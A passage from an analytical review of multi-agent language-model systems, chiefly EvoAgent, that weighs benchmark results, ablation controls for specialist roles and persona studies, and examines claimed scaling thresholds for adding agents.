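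Results on reasoning tasks were similar. On a smaller version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a single agent levelled off near 29% even with a million tokens, and majority voting peaked at about 360,000 tokens and then declined. EvoMAS reached 44.5%. More samples alone would probably not have closed that gap.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* reports smaller gains on MMLU-Pro. At comparable computation, debate scored 1.3 points above self-consistency and a mixture of agents scored 2.7 points above it. Debate was the more efficient method only when it had more agents than rounds. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on the same benchmark, a mixture of agents lost by seven points, possibly because it used copies of one small model, while this one could combine different models. A vote among those models, without communication, would show whether the mixing or the communication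 helped. The gains also come from a graph of the best settings, and computation was not matched question by question.

Beating other generated systems is weaker evidence. *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) builds teams at random from a short list of parts, such as a role-playing reasoner, a debate and a majority vote, and keeps the team that does best on practice questions. This method beat earlier automatic methods on four of five benchmarks, and its search was cheaper. But the search can return a design that is just a five-sample majority vote, so a system can score well without any communication between agents. The success of such a simple search also suggests that the more elaborate ones were not finding much.

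### EvoAgent in other researchers' tests

Several later papers use EvoAgent as a baseline. *EvoMAS* is one of the few that also include a majority vote. Each cell below gives the score in percent for a single agent, the vote and EvoAgent, in that order.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 33.2 / 36.4 / 48.2 | 37.8 / 44.3 / 43.5 | 27.4 / 32.2 / 36.7 |
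| WorkBench | 40.1 / 39.3 / 41.8 | 35.6 / 36.4 / 36.2 | 30.1 / 33.3 / 33.4 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 23.0 / 24.1 / 24.6 | 36.3 / 38.0 / 38.8 | 40.8 / 42.8 / 43.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.6 / 30.3 / 36.1 | 50.2 / 33.8 / 51.8 | 56.4 / 36.5 / 53.3 |

EvoAgent beat the single agent in 11 of the 12 cells and the vote in 10. Many of its leads over the vote are under a point, and the two largest, on SWE-bench Verified, mean little because the vote did much worse there than a single agent. The results on BIG-Bench Extra Hard matter most because its answers are easy to count. On that benchmark, EvoAgent led the vote by 12 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 4.5 with Qwen3-Coder, and trailed it slightly with Qwen3-235B. These results support EvoAgent, but the vote did not have a matched budget, and this version of EvoAgent, unlike the published one, could carry helpers over from one question to the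 next.

The largest independent test is by Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?* They rebuilt six multi-agent systems in a common framework, BenchAgent, and compared them with a single agent on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks. They used GPT-4.1 throughout and ran everything three times. EvoAgent averaged 79.7% and the single agent 76.7%, and EvoAgent led by about three points in every run. The other five systems scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent.

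EvoAgent used 1.27 times as many tokens overall, so the overall result is inconclusive. The figures for eight of the benchmarks are more informative. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then tokens per question.

| Benchmark | Single agent | EvoAgent |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 78.3 / 13,052 | 94.6 / 8,777 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 63.1 / 77,984 | 69.8 / 68,631 |
| DROP (reading) | 90.2 / 7,945 | 94.5 / 5,316 |
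| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 86.3 / 31,859 | 85.8 / 31,844 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 94.2 / 5,758 | 94.0 / 6,934 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 85.0 / 17,277 | 81.2 / 28,274 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 67.7 / 20,787 | 62.8 / 65,556 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 48.9 / 61,904 | 36.7 / 89,705 |

EvoAgent did better than a single agent on the three benchmarks where it clearly used fewer tokens, so those gains satisfy the directional rule. It did worse on the four where it used more. BIG-Bench Hard accounts for about 65 of the 101 extra questions EvoAgent got right. Without that benchmark, its overall lead would be 1.2 points.

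EvoAgent's lower token use is odd, because the published procedure starts with the single agent's answer and adds at least nine calls, so it should always use more. Each call in Fu and colleagues' version must therefore use fewer tokens than a run of their single agent, which can take up to 15 steps and run Python code. Some of the gain on BIG-Bench Hard may come from that difference in procedure or from the prompts rather than from the helpers. The natural control would be to make the same low-token calls without helpers, but the comparison included neither this nor a voting baseline.

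The gain also did not extend to GAIA's web and file tasks. EvoAgent solved 60 of the 165 tasks and the single agent solved 62. With Qwen3-32B, EvoAgent solved 40 and the single agent solved 51. EvoAgent used 3.4 times as many tokens as the single agent in both comparisons. These are single runs, but they show no sign of a coordination effect on this kind of task.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, did far better on GAIA when Fu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 and let it create agents as it worked. It solved 110 of the tasks with about 53,000 tokens each, while BenchAgent's single agent used 460,000. Such large differences in accuracy and token use suggest that BenchAgent's single agent was inefficient, at least on GAIA. They don't show that the extra agents helped, because Claude Code has its own software and limits, and Fu and colleagues did not run it with one agent for comparison.

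## Whether the specialist roles do any work

Even where EvoAgent beats a single agent, the specialist roles may not be the reason, because each helper adds more than a role label. Its description also includes some analysis of the task, and it makes one more attempt at the answer. The trivia example printed in the paper, which asks for a story containing the answers to five questions, includes all three.

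| Contribution | In the trivia example | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | "You are a sports historian" | A generic helper, such as "You are a helpful assistant", in the same loop |
| Task analysis | The names Cliff Thorburn and Michael Holding | The same description, given to the base model in a single call |
| Another attempt | A second complete story | An independent resample, in which the base model answers the original prompt again |

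A generic helper can replace the whole description or only the label, and running both versions divides the gain further. Let "label" be the score of the loop when each description is just a job title, and "generic" the score when every helper is a plain assistant. Then

full − base = (full − label) + (label − generic) + (generic − base)

The first bracket is the value of the task analysis, the second is the value of the job title, and the third is the value of extra attempts and merging. If the third bracket accounts for nearly all of the gain, the system doesn't need specialists.

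As with a vote, these runs need a temperature above 0, or a generic helper would mostly repeat the first answer.

### EvoAgent's own tests

Yuan and colleagues tested Overgen, which produces three drafts in one response, and PromptRefine, which rewrites the prompt and uses no helpers. On travel plans, they also tested Suggest, a variant in which specialists only comment on the plan and the base model revises it. Each cell gives the percentage of commonsense constraints met, then the percentage of hard constraints met. The Self-Refine figure is the average of its separate scores for the two models.

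| Method | Average | GPT-3.5 | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 59.5 / 13.7 | 57.3 / 11.0 | 61.7 / 16.4 |
| Self-Refine | 60.9 / 9.1 | 56.0 / 3.1 | 65.8 / 15.0 |
| Suggest | 61.7 / 8.4 | 57.5 / 5.7 | 65.8 / 11.0 |
| Overgen | 61.4 / 10.7 | 56.3 / 9.0 | 66.5 / 12.4 |
| PromptRefine | 63.0 / 13.8 | 61.2 / 11.0 | 64.9 / 16.7 |
| EvoAgent | 68.9 / 14.0 | 64.2 / 11.0 | 73.5 / 16.9 |

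The specialists in Suggest also had descriptions, but they gave advice instead of writing complete plans. Suggest's plans scored 7.2 points lower than EvoAgent's on commonsense and 5.6 points lower on the hard constraints, so most of EvoAgent's gain depended on helpers writing complete plans. The base model can copy a specific flight or room from a complete plan, but it has to find one itself when it gets only advice.

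Comparing Suggest with Self-Refine comes close to testing specialists against a generic helper. Their feedback prompts are nearly the same, except that a generated specialist gives the advice in Suggest and "a helpful assistant that provides feedback" gives it in Self-Refine. On average, the specialists' advice scored 0.8 points higher on commonsense and 0.7 points lower on the hard constraints. With GPT-3.5 it scored slightly higher on both measures, but with Gemini-Pro it tied on one and scored four points lower on the other. Specialist descriptions thus made no consistent difference to helpers that only advise, though they might still matter for helpers that write plans.

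PromptRefine comes closest to giving the description to the base model. With GPT-3.5, it gained 3.9 points on commonsense without any helpers, more than half of EvoAgent's 6.9-point gain.

The Gemini-Pro results are harder to interpret because direct answering produced no plan for 10% of the requests. If a missing plan counts as failing every constraint, the plans that direct answering produced met 68.6% of the commonsense constraints, compared with 73.5% for EvoAgent, which always produced a plan. About seven points of EvoAgent's 12-point lead would then come from always producing a plan, and only five from better plans. On the hard constraints, the plans from direct answering would score slightly higher than EvoAgent's, at 18.2% against 16.9%. However, the requests that got no plan may have been the hardest ones, which would make this adjustment unfair to EvoAgent.

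The most important control missing from Yuan and colleagues' work is the full loop with generic helpers, which would have required changing only one part of the prompt. They also didn't give a helper's description to the base model or draw independent samples at a higher temperature. Another useful control would swap descriptions between requests, so that each helper gets a description of the usual length and style but with analysis of the wrong task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's placebo debate swapped messages in the same way and scored nearly as well as the real debate.

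### Where the answer first appears

The sports historian's description already names Thorburn and Holding, the answers to two of the questions. Recalling the answers is the hard part of the task, and for these two questions it was done before the historian started. The historian's stated job is only to provide "context and insight" about Thorburn and Holding.

The base model wrote that description after reading the questions and its current story, so the names must have come from either the first draft or the call that created the helper. The first draft is quite likely the source, since GPT-4 answering directly already included 75.4% of the trivia answers in its stories. Yuan and colleagues don't print the first draft or the helpers' stories, so we can't tell which.

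If the names first appeared in the description, writing it served as a reasoning step, which a single agent could do by listing the answers before writing the story. If the names were already in the draft, the description only repeated them. The sports historian role did not help the model recall the snooker player's name in either case.

This doesn't hold for every printed example. On the question about a planet's orbit, the chain-of-thought answer correctly said the Sun must be at a focus of the ellipse, but mistook the right point for the centre. The descriptions of the mathematician and the astronomer also mention the focus but don't say which point it is. Both helpers then chose the right point, so the correction happened in the helpers' own calls.

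The travel descriptions fall in between. One has a tourism expert consider the budget, the opening hours and the distance between attractions and the hotel. This is a sensible checklist, but the base model could use it without the expert role.

The trivia task could be used to test this across all 100 stories. A program could search each description for correct answers that were missing from the draft, then search the helper's story for correct answers that were missing from both. Only the answers found in the second search would be the helper's own contribution. The test would need no new model calls if the logs still exist.

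### What generated teams turn out to contain

Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the teams in the six generated systems they had compared with a vote. They found redundant roles, designs that hardly adapted to the task, and searches that often led back to sampling and voting.

#### Redundant roles

DyLAN provides the most direct test of roles. On GPQA-Diamond, a team of generic assistants scored 54.4% and a team with task-specific experts scored 53.4%. The difference is less than two of the 166 questions, so the two teams did about equally well. This is good evidence that the expert descriptions added little. It is weaker evidence about EvoAgent, because DyLAN's descriptions contained no analysis of the particular question.

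The DyLAN agents also all agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Agreement is a problem only when the answer is wrong. If the 70% applies to GPQA-Diamond, where DyLAN with GPT-4o answered 53% correctly, the agents must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 17% of the questions. The different roles didn't produce different opinions on those questions, where disagreement might have been useful.

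In MAS-Zero, a verifier chooses among answers from four standard methods and five rounds of newly designed teams. It chose the new teams' answers less than 15% of the time, although choosing evenly among the nine candidates would have given 56%. As the verifier, GPT-4o chose the first candidate, a plain chain of thought, more than 45% of the time. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards candidates that appear early in the prompt. The later answers may also have been no better, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Shuffling the order of the candidates would be a better test. Either way, the system runs five rounds of team design that rarely affect the answer.

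#### Similar designs for different tasks

MAS-Orchestra used almost only two of its four kinds of sub-agent, the self-critic and the debate. Jwalapuram and colleagues describe its choices as insensitive to difficulty, partly because it used debate more on GPQA-Diamond (85%) than on the harder HLE-Maths (79%). But the share of debates fell to 44% on software issues and 29% on the finance task, so its choices did vary with the type of task, although they were almost always between the same two expensive methods.

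MaAS varied more, though apparently because of cost. On BrowseComp-Plus, where prompts are long, 74% of its steps with GPT-5 were plain single calls, and it made 1.4 calls per question. On GPQA-Diamond, it spread six calls per question almost evenly over the available methods. Jwalapuram and colleagues think GPT-5 did so well with every method that the controller had little to learn from except the price.

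#### Searches that rediscover voting

Seven of the 14 final AFlow designs that Jwalapuram and colleagues inspected ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is self-consistency with three samples. Four of those seven scored below the baseline, which used five samples.

ADAS also did best when its designs included voting. On GPQA-Diamond, designs with self-consistency, a form of voting, averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the average for all its designs. More specialised forms of coordination made almost no difference. ADAS's accuracy often peaked early in the search and then fell. These are correlations, so voting may not have caused the gain, but nothing in them suggests that the search discovered useful specialists.

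### Expert personas in a single prompt

Experiments that call a model once, without merging outputs, can isolate the effect of the role label. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested the largest set of roles. It tried 162 roles, including 112 occupations, with nine open models from four families on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. No role did significantly better than using no role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the question's subject did only slightly better than other roles.

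Choosing the best role separately for each question raised accuracy a lot, but the choice depended on knowing the right answer. The gain therefore isn't strong evidence for a system that writes specialists on demand, because with many tries, some role will be right by luck. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking a role at random.

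Their roles were short and fixed in advance. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) came closer to EvoAgent by having a model generate an expert role for each question. The role could be broad ("expert in history"), focused ("expert in ancient history") or niche ("expert in Minoan civilization"). They tested nine open models on 27 tasks at temperature 0.

Expert personas either improved performance or had no statistically significant effect on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of expert. This is a weak standard, because an expert with no effect also meets it. The best results were with Llama-3.1-70B, where focused experts significantly improved performance on about ten of the 27 tasks and reduced it on none. With Gemma-2-27B, niche experts reduced performance on about six tasks and improved it on about three.

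A benefit on ten tasks is evidence that generated labels help, at least with that model. The label may also include some analysis of the problem. An "expert in properties of the ceiling function", for example, contains a hint about which mathematics to use. Luz de Araujo and colleagues would need to compare such an expert with the same hint and no persona to separate the effect of the persona from that of the hint.

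They also tested personas that should make no difference, such as a name or a favourite colour. The worst of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. This figure overstates the typical effect because it covers only the worst persona in each group, but small changes in a prompt can still cause large changes in the score. A gain from one expert prompt over one plain prompt is therefore weak evidence of expertise unless the experimenters also try several irrelevant prompts.

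#### Facts and presentation

Personas may help with some tasks and harm performance on others. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas at three lengths. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that a persona prompt pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

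On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers out of ten, personas raised scores in five of eight categories. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Some of the improvement is in presentation. In one example, the writing expert's email asking for feedback had a subject line and a list of specific questions, and its grade rose from 7 to 9. In another, the model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice without a persona but got it wrong as a maths expert, and its grade fell from 9 to 1.5.

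Helpers could therefore be more useful for a travel plan or a report than for a factual question. But a user might get the same benefit by asking the base model for a clear format.

Hu and colleagues also tested models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Every persona improved these models' grades in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text in the prompt rather than the persona's expertise. The result is roughly what one would expect if generic helpers were enough, although the experiment didn't include neutral text of the same length for comparison.

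None of these studies tested the long, request-specific descriptions that EvoAgent writes. They give good reason to doubt that the job title helps, but much less reason to doubt that the analysis following it does. In a related test, AOrchestra solved about four more of 50 tasks when it passed selected context to its sub-agents. The standard prompt stayed the same throughout, so useful information can help without any change of role.

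### Different roles or different models

Roles could help a team even if they don't improve any one agent, because a vote works better when the agents make different mistakes. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of varying roles and varying models separately, with the same number of calls in each condition. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. The table gives the highest average accuracy, in percent, for any team size from two to 16.

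| Team | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9 | 77.4 |

Personas alone added about half a point, while mixing models added about six. EvoAgent uses one model with different roles, so the second row is the closest comparison.

But personas added more than five points when the models already differed, which is hard to explain if roles do nothing. Perhaps some personas suit one model better than another. Yang and colleagues also report a larger gain on formal logic, where 16 copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.9% in a vote without personas and 54.8% with them. In the same test, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.6 points and Mistral-7B lost 0.8. So personas can sometimes help usefully even though the average gain is small, at least with small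 models.

The formal-logic results also weaken the case for mixing models. Yang and colleagues report that a mixed team beat the best single model by up to 14 points, but that gap was measured after debate, which lowered the scores of most single-model teams. In the vote, a mixed team with personas scored from 1.6 points below to 4.0 points above the best single-model team with personas. Someone who already knows which model is best might gain little by adding the others.

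Some of the largest gains probably have nothing to do with diversity. GPT-5 mini scored 0–6% on formal logic without personas and 35–55% with them. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the low scores almost certainly come from a problem with the answer format that the persona prompts happened to fix.

#### Answers that only sound different

A measurement by Yang and colleagues helps explain why giving agents different personas often has less effect than giving them different models. They calculated how varied the agents' written answers were, using essentially the same formula that AgentInit applies to role descriptions. A value of 1 means all the answers are alike. The results below are for votes on ARC, a set of school science questions.

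| Team | Variety of answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 1.20 | 81.3 |
| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5 |
| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8 |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5 |

Personas made the text more varied than mixing models did, but hardly changed accuracy. A nutritionist and an anthropologist can give different reasons for the same wrong answer, and only the answer counts in a vote. A system that selects helpers for varied wording, as AgentInit does with descriptions, may therefore be selecting for something that does little to improve accuracy.

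Yang and colleagues argue that variety among correct answers is what matters, because it predicts accuracy much better than overall variety does. Their argument is partly circular, because when more agents are right, there are more correct answers to compare, which tends to raise the measured variety among them.

*Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) compares assigned roles with plain resampling on 500 questions about images. In one condition, a single model played a proponent, an opponent and a mediator. In the other, it produced three lines of reasoning at a higher temperature.

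| Model | Three roles (%) | Higher temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3 VL | 64.8 | 63.6 |

The roles did better with all three models, but only by six or seven questions each. They were also roles in an argument rather than fields of expertise, so they gave the agents different things to do. A team that mixed the three models scored 72.4%, 2.2 points above the best single model with roles.

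*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, takes a more favourable view, concluding that differences in agents' roles consistently improve multi-agent systems. But its category of different roles also includes agents that run on different models, and it mentions unequal access to information. A gain from a second model or from a document only one agent can see would count as support for roles, so the survey doesn't settle whether a new role description alone improves a system.

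Prompts and models can also interact. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, ran 208 group discussions and measured how similarly the agents behaved, on a scale where 1 means identical behaviour. The average similarity was 0.85 in groups where all agents used the same model and 0.56 in groups that mixed models. Removing the structure from the prompts made the mixed groups about as uniform as the single-model groups. Different models may thus need suitable prompts before their differences appear, which would fit the large combined gain that Yang and colleagues found. This link is tentative because El Kandoussi measured behaviour, not accuracy.

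Communication between agents can remove the variety that roles create. In *More Is Not More* (2026), adding personas raised one measure of the range of opinions by 82% in a multi-turn set-up but by only 15% in a multi-agent one. Agents with different personas converged on much the same story, in which childhood and the media shape people's attitudes and exposure to others changes those attitudes. EvoAgent's helpers don't read one another's answers, which should protect them from some of this, but they may still drift towards the current plan if they see it.

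## Whether gains hold across model sizes and tasks

Yuan and colleagues write that EvoAgent brings "consistent improvements among each LLM". Their results support this on three language tasks, less clearly on travel plans, and hardly at all on long science tasks. Most of the models they used came out in 2023, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

### Language tasks

Each cell lists three percentage scores: direct answering, the best other method Yuan and colleagues tried, and EvoAgent with one helper and three rounds.

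| Model | Logic puzzles | Trivia stories | Word association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 4.0 / 33.5 / 35.5 | 28.0 / 46.0 / 49.6 | 0.0 / 18.0 / 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.0 / 68.0 / 71.5 | 56.2 / 59.2 / 60.8 | 76.3 / 76.3 / 79.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60.5 / 69.0 / 77.0 | 75.4 / 82.0 / 84.4 | 79.4 / 83.6 / 84.5 |

EvoAgent came first in all nine cells, but several of its leads are small. With Llama-2-13B, it solved 71 of the 200 logic puzzles, and Self-Refine solved 67. It solved seven more than AutoAgents with GPT-3.5 and 16 more with GPT-4. Only the GPT-4 lead is larger than the margin of error of about 14 puzzles. The word-association scores are consistent with a total of 97 target words, so EvoAgent's lead over AutoAgents with GPT-4 is about one word. Nine first places out of nine are still unlikely to be pure luck, but EvoAgent also made more calls than most of the methods it beat.

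EvoAgent's large gains over direct answering with Llama-2-13B are partly an artefact. No puzzle has more than five houses, so random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time, but the model scored only 4% when answering directly. It probably failed to give its answers in a form the scoring program accepted. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score to 26% in a single call, so EvoAgent itself added at most 9.5 points.

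On the logic puzzles, EvoAgent's gain over direct answering shrinks as models get better, from 31.5 points with Llama-2-13B to 23.5 with GPT-3.5, 17 with Llama-3.1-70B and 16.5 with GPT-4. But stronger models make fewer errors for EvoAgent to fix. It removed between a third and just under half of the errors with each model, with no clear trend.

A model's starting score doesn't determine the gain either. On the trivia stories, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B both started at about 56%. EvoAgent added 4.6 points to GPT-3.5's score and 18.1 to Llama's.

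AgentVerse and AutoAgents, the two competing systems that generate experts, depended more on the model than EvoAgent did. Both scored below plain chain-of-thought on all three tasks with Llama-2-13B, but matched or beat it on all three with GPT-4. EvoAgent's procedure may be easier for a weak model to follow, because each call requires just one description or one answer.

Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT models differ in training data and methods as well as scale, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI also hasn't published the sizes of these GPT models. Measuring the effect of size would require running EvoAgent on several sizes of one model family.

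### Travel plans

The next table compares direct answering with EvoAgent on TravelPlanner. The last two columns convert percentages into numbers of plans out of 180.

| Model | Commonsense constraints met (%) | Hard constraints met (%) | Plans meeting every commonsense constraint | Plans meeting every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64.7 → 60.1 | 3.1 → 4.5 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3 → 64.2 | 11.0 → 11.0 | 7 → 14 | 0 → 2 |
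| Gemini-Pro | 61.7 → 73.5 | 16.4 → 16.9 | 14 → 23 | 1 → 3 |
| GPT-4 | 79.4 → 81.5 | 27.5 → 31.4 | 28 → 38 | 4 → 13 |

Mistral-7B is a clear exception to the claim of consistent improvement. It produced no fully acceptable plan with either method, and EvoAgent lowered its commonsense score by almost five points.

GPT-4's final pass rate rose from 2.2% to 7.2%, or from four of 180 plans to 13. This is probably a real improvement, because even if no request passed under both methods, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about one time in 20. But the other 167 plans still broke at least one constraint.

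Here stronger models show larger gains in complete plans, the opposite of the pattern on the logic puzzles. This is largely because a plan passes only if it meets every constraint, so fixing one or two mistakes counts only when the rest of the plan is already right. GPT-4 gained two points on individual commonsense constraints, much less than Gemini-Pro, yet had the largest gain in complete plans.

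### Science tasks by length

In ScienceWorld, EvoAgent creates one helper for each action. Scores are the average percentage of sub-tasks completed. The published averages imply that 12 of the 30 tasks are long, 8 are medium and 10 are short.

| Task length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with EvoAgent | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with EvoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 6.3 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| Medium | 19.9 | 18.9 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
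| Short | 27.9 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 48.7 |
| All | 17.1 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 30.4 |

The ten short tasks account for about 94% of EvoAgent's overall gain with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. On medium tasks, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with EvoAgent. Scores on the long tasks rose by less than a point on average, although these tasks cost the most.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that longer contexts weaken multi-agent systems. The scores also fit another explanation, that each merging call can replace a good action with a bad one and long tasks have more of these calls.

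### Four kinds of team on six benchmarks

A much larger study looks at how the task affects the value of extra agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five architectures, a single agent and four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and checks the results.
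- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents exchange some messages.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, revised from a study first posted in December 2025. The researchers designed the teams themselves, so the results apply more to coordination in general than to generated specialists.

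They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every architecture had the same prompts and tools. The table gives average success rates in percent. Those marked "about" are calculated from published relative changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts) | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
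| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |

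Kim and colleagues report relative changes ranging from +80.8%, a 28-point gain by the centralised team on financial research, to −70.0%, a 40-point loss by the independent agents on PlanCraft. The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

The researchers' example from PlanCraft shows how a team can create unnecessary work. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team has one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Assigning agents to the first two jobs is pointless, because the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

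Financial research is easier to divide among agents. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent tends to do these one at a time and run out of steps before covering them all.

The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every architecture, but their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that a centralised team used about three times as many tokens as a single agent, and a hybrid team nearly five times as many. The discrepancy may come from prompts that the first measure leaves out. The teams' losses are convincing either way, since extra tokens should not have hurt their performance. Their gain on financial research is less certain, particularly because Kim and colleagues did not compare the teams with a vote over several single-agent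 answers.

#### Where the 45% threshold comes from

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring declining returns, and eventually losses, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's items. The arithmetic of discussion described earlier leads to a similar expectation, since a group that is mostly right has more correct answers that discussion could change to wrong ones.

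The 45% comes from a regression, a formula fitted to predict each configuration's success rate. Its 20 parameters cover the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the task, several measures of coordination, and some combinations of these. According to the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × S

where S is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at S = 0.17 and negative above it. Kim and colleagues convert this to about 45%. By their own benchmark scores the average is already about 46%, and the threshold should lie a little above the average, so 45% is a rough figure.

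The formula's cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains only about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting. A version with just the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the other 16 parameters add very little. Of the four versions Kim and colleagues compare, the full formula does worst on AIC, a standard score that penalises extra parameters.

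The term behind the threshold is also fragile, because it is statistically significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004) but not in one that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score stays significant as a separate term, but its coefficient is positive, which mostly means that, as expected, teams do well on the same tasks as single agents.

The formula is better at choosing an architecture. For configurations not used to fit it, it picked the best of the five architectures 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a rule that uses only the model's capability. But all of these configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the formula has trouble predicting success rates on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it.

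Their results include exceptions to the threshold. On WorkBench, a single agent scored 62.9%, and the decentralised team still did better. With OpenAI's models on financial research, the single agent averaged 46.5% and the centralised team averaged 79%. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter at least as much as how well a single agent does.

### The same rule with a customer in the conversation

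In all six benchmarks, the agent gets a task and then works without further input from a user. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in customer service, where a user supplies information bit by bit. Another language model played the customer. The tasks came from τ²-bench, which covers an airline, a shop and a telecoms company and requires the agent to follow a written policy.

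The study, published in October 2026, covers about 7,950 conversations. It used a team of three agents running on the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked things up and made changes, and a policy adviser. Together, the agents could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

Thirteen combinations of model and company passed Yang and Shi's basic checks that the team was working. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The rule correctly predicted a loss in the ten combinations where the single agent was clearly above 45%. But always choosing the single agent would have been right there too. The useful test is at lower scores, and only two combinations were clearly below 45%:

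| Model and company | Single agent (%) | Team (%) | Team with no token limit (%) | Single agent that plans and reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, telecoms | 32.7 | 19.3 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecoms | 34.0 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 45.3 |

The rule predicts a gain in both telecoms rows, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. The airline row is too close to 45% to count. With the token limit removed, the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens.

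The single agent in the last column also drafted a plan and reviewed it before acting, under the same token limit as the team. It beat the team in both telecoms rows, so the losses came from dividing the work, or something that accompanied it, not from planning and reviewing.

One possible explanation for the team's loss is a design flaw: the orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the tools it was telling the database agent to use. Only 25% of its orders to change something were carried out exactly as written, below the 90% minimum Yang and Shi had set in advance. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the figure to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the study with that fix. A better-built team might lose by less, or not at all.

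The results also depend on the simulated customer. When Yang and Shi switched to the benchmark's usual simulator, the team went from a tie to a ten-point gain on airline tasks with GPT-5 nano. Yang and Shi couldn't tell whether the team's losses grow with model capability, because the results varied too much between companies.

### Gains that need a strong model

On their four standard benchmarks, Jwalapuram and colleagues see clear gains from generated systems only on HLE-Maths, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At first this looks like the reverse of Kim and colleagues' rule. The table compares a vote of five with three of the systems, in percent.

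| Model | Vote of five | DyLAN | MAS-Zero | MaAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
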